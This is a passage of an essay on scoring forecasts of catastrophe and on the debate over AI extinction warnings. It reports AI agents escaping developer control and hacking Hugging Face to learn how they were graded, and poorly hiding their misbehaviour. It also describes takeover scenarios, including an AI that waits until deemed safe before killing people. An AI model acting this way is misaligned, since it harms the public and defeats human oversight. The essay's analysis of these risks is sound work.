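*Proper weighted scoring rules* avoid this by weighting the questions instead of the answers. In one version, forecasters give the chance that the outcome will exceed each of a range of levels. Their answers for the high levels count more, and every case is scored, including those where nothing extreme happened. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this method again ranked the perfect forecaster ahead of the extremist, with a penalty of 0.018 against 0.575. The forecaster who always predicted the average scored 0.019, so the rule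 was much better at detecting gross exaggeration than at recognising skill.

Weighted rules also fail when the sample contains no disasters. If no outcome passes the threshold, the best score goes to whoever gave the extreme region the lowest probability, whether or not that was right. Lerch and colleagues tested this with samples of 100, in a case where the true distribution had a heavier tail than the wrong forecast. As they raised the threshold, the rules increasingly favoured the wrong forecast. Such a rule therefore automatically ranks the dismisser first for an event that has not happened yet.

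More data would not solve every problem with scoring. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that two forecasts can get almost the same expected score under a proper rule even if they imply completely different extremes. For example, a forecaster could take a bell curve and add a one-in-a-billion chance that losses follow a power law. The power law would account for nearly all the risk of sufficiently large losses, but adding it would barely change the expected score.

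Cost-weighted scores, which apply the expected-loss approach to forecasters, are closer to what a listener needs. According to *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), evaluators have to adjust the error costs as events become rarer. But somebody must choose those costs, and the choice can decide who scores better, as it did with Finley's tornado forecasts. People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be will also disagree about the score. Until the catastrophe happens, the only recorded losses are from false alarms.

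MacKay describes a proper way to pay an earthquake forecaster that treats the two errors differently. If she gives a probability of *q*, she receives 1 − *q* units, but loses −ln *q* units if an earthquake comes. When the risk is normally below one in a million, she collects nearly her full pay. Raising her forecast from one in a million to one in ten would reduce that pay by almost a tenth, but would cut her loss after an earthquake from about 13.8 units to 2.3. On average, she earns most by reporting the probability she believes. MacKay would probably forbid a forecast of zero.

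This arrangement works for earthquakes because someone will still be there to collect the penalty. If the event were human extinction, she would receive 1 − *q* in every year when anyone could pay her and would never pay the penalty, so her best forecast would be the lowest one allowed. The lowest forecast would also earn the best Brier and logarithmic scores, because only survivors can add them up. These scores are proper on average over both outcomes, but survivors always score the outcome in which the catastrophe did not happen. This is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, and no choice of weights can remove it.

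*Reciprocal scoring* works around the missing outcome by rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. It relies on the assumptions that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Once a tournament has published its results, later forecasters can copy its median. Alexander's vulcanologists who secretly consult the same rock would also score very well, because they can predict one another perfectly.

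Forecasters can also build a record on questions that will be answered soon. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on its short-term questions with their estimates of various existential risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The Institute can repeat the comparison in 2030, when more answers will be known. For now, a good short-term record is little help in choosing between a forecaster who thinks extinction is likely and one who dismisses it, so a listener has to examine their reasons.

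## Dismissal of warnings about artificial intelligence

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique companies use to train AI models from human feedback. In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if developers go as fast as they can, and that it is reasonably likely that many people would die. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a similar warning at the same event from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

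Few people who hear a warning about artificial intelligence could check it. Critics offer several reasons to dismiss such warnings. The most developed come from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that scoring forecasts can expose exaggerated estimates of tiny risks.

### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster has basically three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor think there are none for extinction caused by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

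A forecaster can estimate some risks from a theory. Astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, and physics shows roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop, so a forecaster of AI catastrophe has to rely on her own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

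Narayanan and Kapoor accept researchers making forecasts of AI catastrophe and companies using them, but object to governments using them. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on a contested belief that a reasonable person could reject. Limiting the open release of AI models, for example, would make companies and users give up something valuable now to guard against a speculative danger. They therefore place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. For the same reason, they look for causes of exaggeration but not underestimation. They say that people who think AI can change the world are more likely to study it, and that a high estimate of the risk has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment.

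They also compare some of the reasoning to Pascal's Wager. In that reasoning, extinction is an unimaginably large loss because it prevents all future lives, so preventing it should always be everyone's first priority. They would object even if only the billions of people now alive counted. A 1% risk would still justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, but they think no method supports the 1% estimate.

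Comparing AI warnings to Pascal's mugging is the weaker of these two objections, because that thought experiment uses a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, while people who warn about AI mostly give probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 2. The more serious objection is that nobody knows where those estimates come from, and it applies regardless of the stakes.

A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what raises it. They need to estimate the danger of heeding a false warning, just as their opponents need to estimate the danger of dismissing a true one.

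They recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This advice is sensible as far as it goes, but requiring a benefit even when the risk is negligible would also rule out buying a fire extinguisher. The reader suggested that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

Who should bear the burden of proof is also disputed. Taleb and colleagues place it on anyone whose actions might ruin everybody, which here would mean the developers. The liberal principle that restrictions on freedom need justification is strongest when people risk only their own lives and money. It is less clear what the principle requires when a company's product might endanger people who never agreed to the risk. The amount of proof required should also depend on the restriction, since a duty to report accidents restricts freedom much less than a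 ban does.

### Zero extinctions, counted in different ways

Some sceptics start from the base rate of human extinction, which so far is zero. Humanity's long survival is good evidence about the risk from supervolcanoes, but not about the risk from superhuman AI, which has never existed.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks for broader classes that superhuman AI might belong to. The table gives his weighted average for each class, mostly over fifty years.

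| What he counts | Average rate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Species that die out after a more capable species appears | 6.7% | Species die out for biological reasons |
| Extinction from a threatening invention | 3.9% | The figure depends heavily on the starting assumption |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.3% | A faulty car differs greatly from an AI with the wrong goals |
| Extinction caused by current AI systems | 0.07% | The extrapolation from past critical incidents is hard to defend |
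| Extinction from known threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | An AI can pursue goals, and an asteroid can't |

Combining these classes in different ways gives estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimate depends most on how much one trusts the comparison with humanity's effect on other animals. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and full of judgement calls, and recommends it only as a starting point.

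No invention has wiped out humanity yet, but the row on inventions shows that the risk estimated from this record depends heavily on how inventions are counted. Freitas-Groff uses a standard starting assumption under which, after *n* harmless inventions, the next has a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of wiping out humanity. His published figures imply that he counted about 81 threatening inventions, which gives a risk of 0.6%. They also imply that he sorted these into about seven categories, which gives 6.3%, about ten times as high.

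Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can choose whichever class suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or low estimate of the risk. He concludes that AI risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging, but that most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above 50%.

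Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite his range as evidence for their side, since its ends differ by a factor of more than 1,600. But even its low end is as high as Buffon's threshold for ignoring a risk, which is the highest of the three proposed. A government could use an estimate this vague to justify considering a cheap precaution, but not to decide whether to halt AI development.

### The tournament of 2022

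The best-known attempt to settle the matter by argument is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting politics and world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 0.25% or lower, and another quarter put it at 12% or higher.

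The lower median is 38 times Buffon's threshold, so it isn't negligible. If the death of everyone alive is again counted as a loss of $80 quadrillion, with no discount for losses decades away, a precaution that removed one thousandth of the risk would be worth about $300 billion.

The gap between 3% and 0.38% matters much more for drastic measures. Suppose a halt to AI development would prevent a tenth of the risk. If the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is right, the halt would lower the chance of extinction by 0.038 percentage points, so it would do more harm than good if it raised that chance by more than 0.038 points in some other way, for example by causing a war. If the experts' figure of 3% is right, the limit would be 0.3 points.

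Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out a problem with using both medians in this way. A forecaster who expects people to take precautions will give a lower estimate, which others may then cite as a reason not to take those precautions.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which were 20% among the concerned participants, all domain experts, and 0.12% among the sceptics, mainly superforecasters. The two groups looked together for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut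 down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

The two groups agreed much more closely about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, for a broader set of outcomes that included large falls in population or well-being. Many of these sceptics therefore expected the danger to come slowly, with time to respond, rather than dismissing it altogether.

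This makes the speed of AI progress important, and the superforecasters have underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on questions that had answers by mid-2025. But on AI progress, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to outcomes that happened, compared with 24.6% from domain experts. Both groups underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

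Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that forecasting experts deserve more trust than AI experts, because specialists tend to forecast worse in their own fields. These results weaken that argument in the case of AI. But they don't show that the superforecasters' extinction estimates are too low by the same factor, since someone can be surprised by how capable AI has become and still expect people to control it.

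### Who is giving the warnings

High estimates of catastrophic risk from AI now come from more than a few outsiders. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will end normal life within a year. He also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Wennerberg accepts that they are sincere but observes that few people outside their circle take them seriously.

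A common explanation for the warnings is that AI companies benefit from the fear. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Customers may conclude that a product that might kill everyone is also capable of office work. A listener has good reason to be wary of evidence selected by an interested party, as does a judge when the prosecutor chooses what to investigate.

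Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He adds that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

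Surveys of researchers are a good answer to the charge that warnings about AI are a marketing plot. They are less effective against the objections of Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that worried researchers may be more likely to respond and that averaging many guesses doesn't help if everyone shares the same bias.

### Whether these warnings belong with the failed ones

Alexander now takes part in the dispute that his fables about guards and volcanoes illustrate. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have made it safe, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker (2026) writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

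Pinker has objected to such scenarios for years. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that they pile one dubious assumption on another. Long arguments do have this weakness, because the chances of their steps multiply. The chance that five steps all hold is about 3% if each has a 50% chance given the ones before, 33% if each has an 80% chance, and 1 in 100,000 if each has a 10% chance. To show that a danger is negligible, a critic therefore has to say which steps are improbable and why, not just count them.

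In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026), Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that the sceptics have a record of failed predictions too. In 2022 GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, and Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures. GPT-4 could do it easily, and Alexander says a later OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below human ability.

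Alexander's argument about the trend in ability is stronger than Pinker's, but it doesn't answer Pinker's other doubts. A system that can solve hard mathematics might still need slow experiments to make a weapon, and it might have no goal that would lead it to use one.

Many failed doom predictions gave exact dates, so a date alone doesn't set a warning apart from them. Most of them lacked a mechanism with early stages that an outsider could check. Christiano describes such a mechanism to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. AI systems speed up AI research until they are far better than people at almost everything, and at some point their developers lose control of them. Slowing down would be difficult, because security at the leading companies is poor and a rival might steal the models and race ahead. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers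 don't slow down, and the chance of takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

The AI Futures Project has published dated forecasts for the early stages, along with its reasons for changing them:

- Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding systems had improved faster than expected.
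- Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, hardly changed their dates in August.
- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said in November that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

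Their main reason for the November change was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

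The surprise supports the first stage of the mechanism, since AI seems to be speeding up AI research sooner than even the people giving the warning expected. It also shows that their model was wrong, and they have no firm explanation of why. METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so the effect could be much less dramatic.

The next year will provide far better evidence about the milestone than about the catastrophe. Suppose people who accept the warning give a 70% chance that the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, and sceptics give 10%. Its arrival would favour the first group by seven to one, and its absence would favour the sceptics by three to one. By contrast, if a listener was undecided between Christiano's 10% and a figure close to zero, a year without a takeover would raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to about 53%.

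If companies did slow down and the milestone didn't appear, the result would also be ambiguous. As with the year 2000 computer problem, one side could say the warnings were wrong and the other could say that acting on them had worked. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety concerns and that OpenAI has joined Anthropic's call for a slower pace.

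Warnings about AI therefore only partly fit the class of failed doom predictions. The early stages they describe are ordinary technology forecasts, and recent forecasts by the people giving these warnings have been too cautious. The last stage, from very capable AI to the loss of human control, has no past case to test it against, so listeners have to judge it by the arguments and by how AI systems behave.

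### Sceptics who want precautions

Recent behaviour by AI agents has changed some sceptics' minds about precautions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to be transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were, and rejected the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In a series of incidents in 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' control. In one, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find out how they were being graded.

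Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They think their belief in gradual change has held up, because the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is reassuring only if later agents are as easy to catch, but many safety researchers expect them to learn to hide their reasoning.

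Kapoor and Narayanan now want company liability for what their agents do, more research on controlling agents, and standards for how companies manage safety. They say that nobody can yet be certain how much AI will help cyberattackers, but that there is enough evidence to justify urgent action. They are willing to act on an uncertain warning when the danger is specific and recent events support the warning.

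Other critics of doom predictions take a similar position. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but says that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. He thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse. Pinker also calls the dangers of AI real and distinguishes work on AI safety from predictions of doom.

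Sceptics disagree with people like Christiano mainly about how much to give up to reduce the risk. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this could take six to twelve months. Christiano admits that few people share his view. A pause of that length could delay useful products and medical research, so a sceptic who puts the risk far below 10% might reasonably oppose it. The same sceptic could still support better security, which would also protect companies from ordinary thieves.
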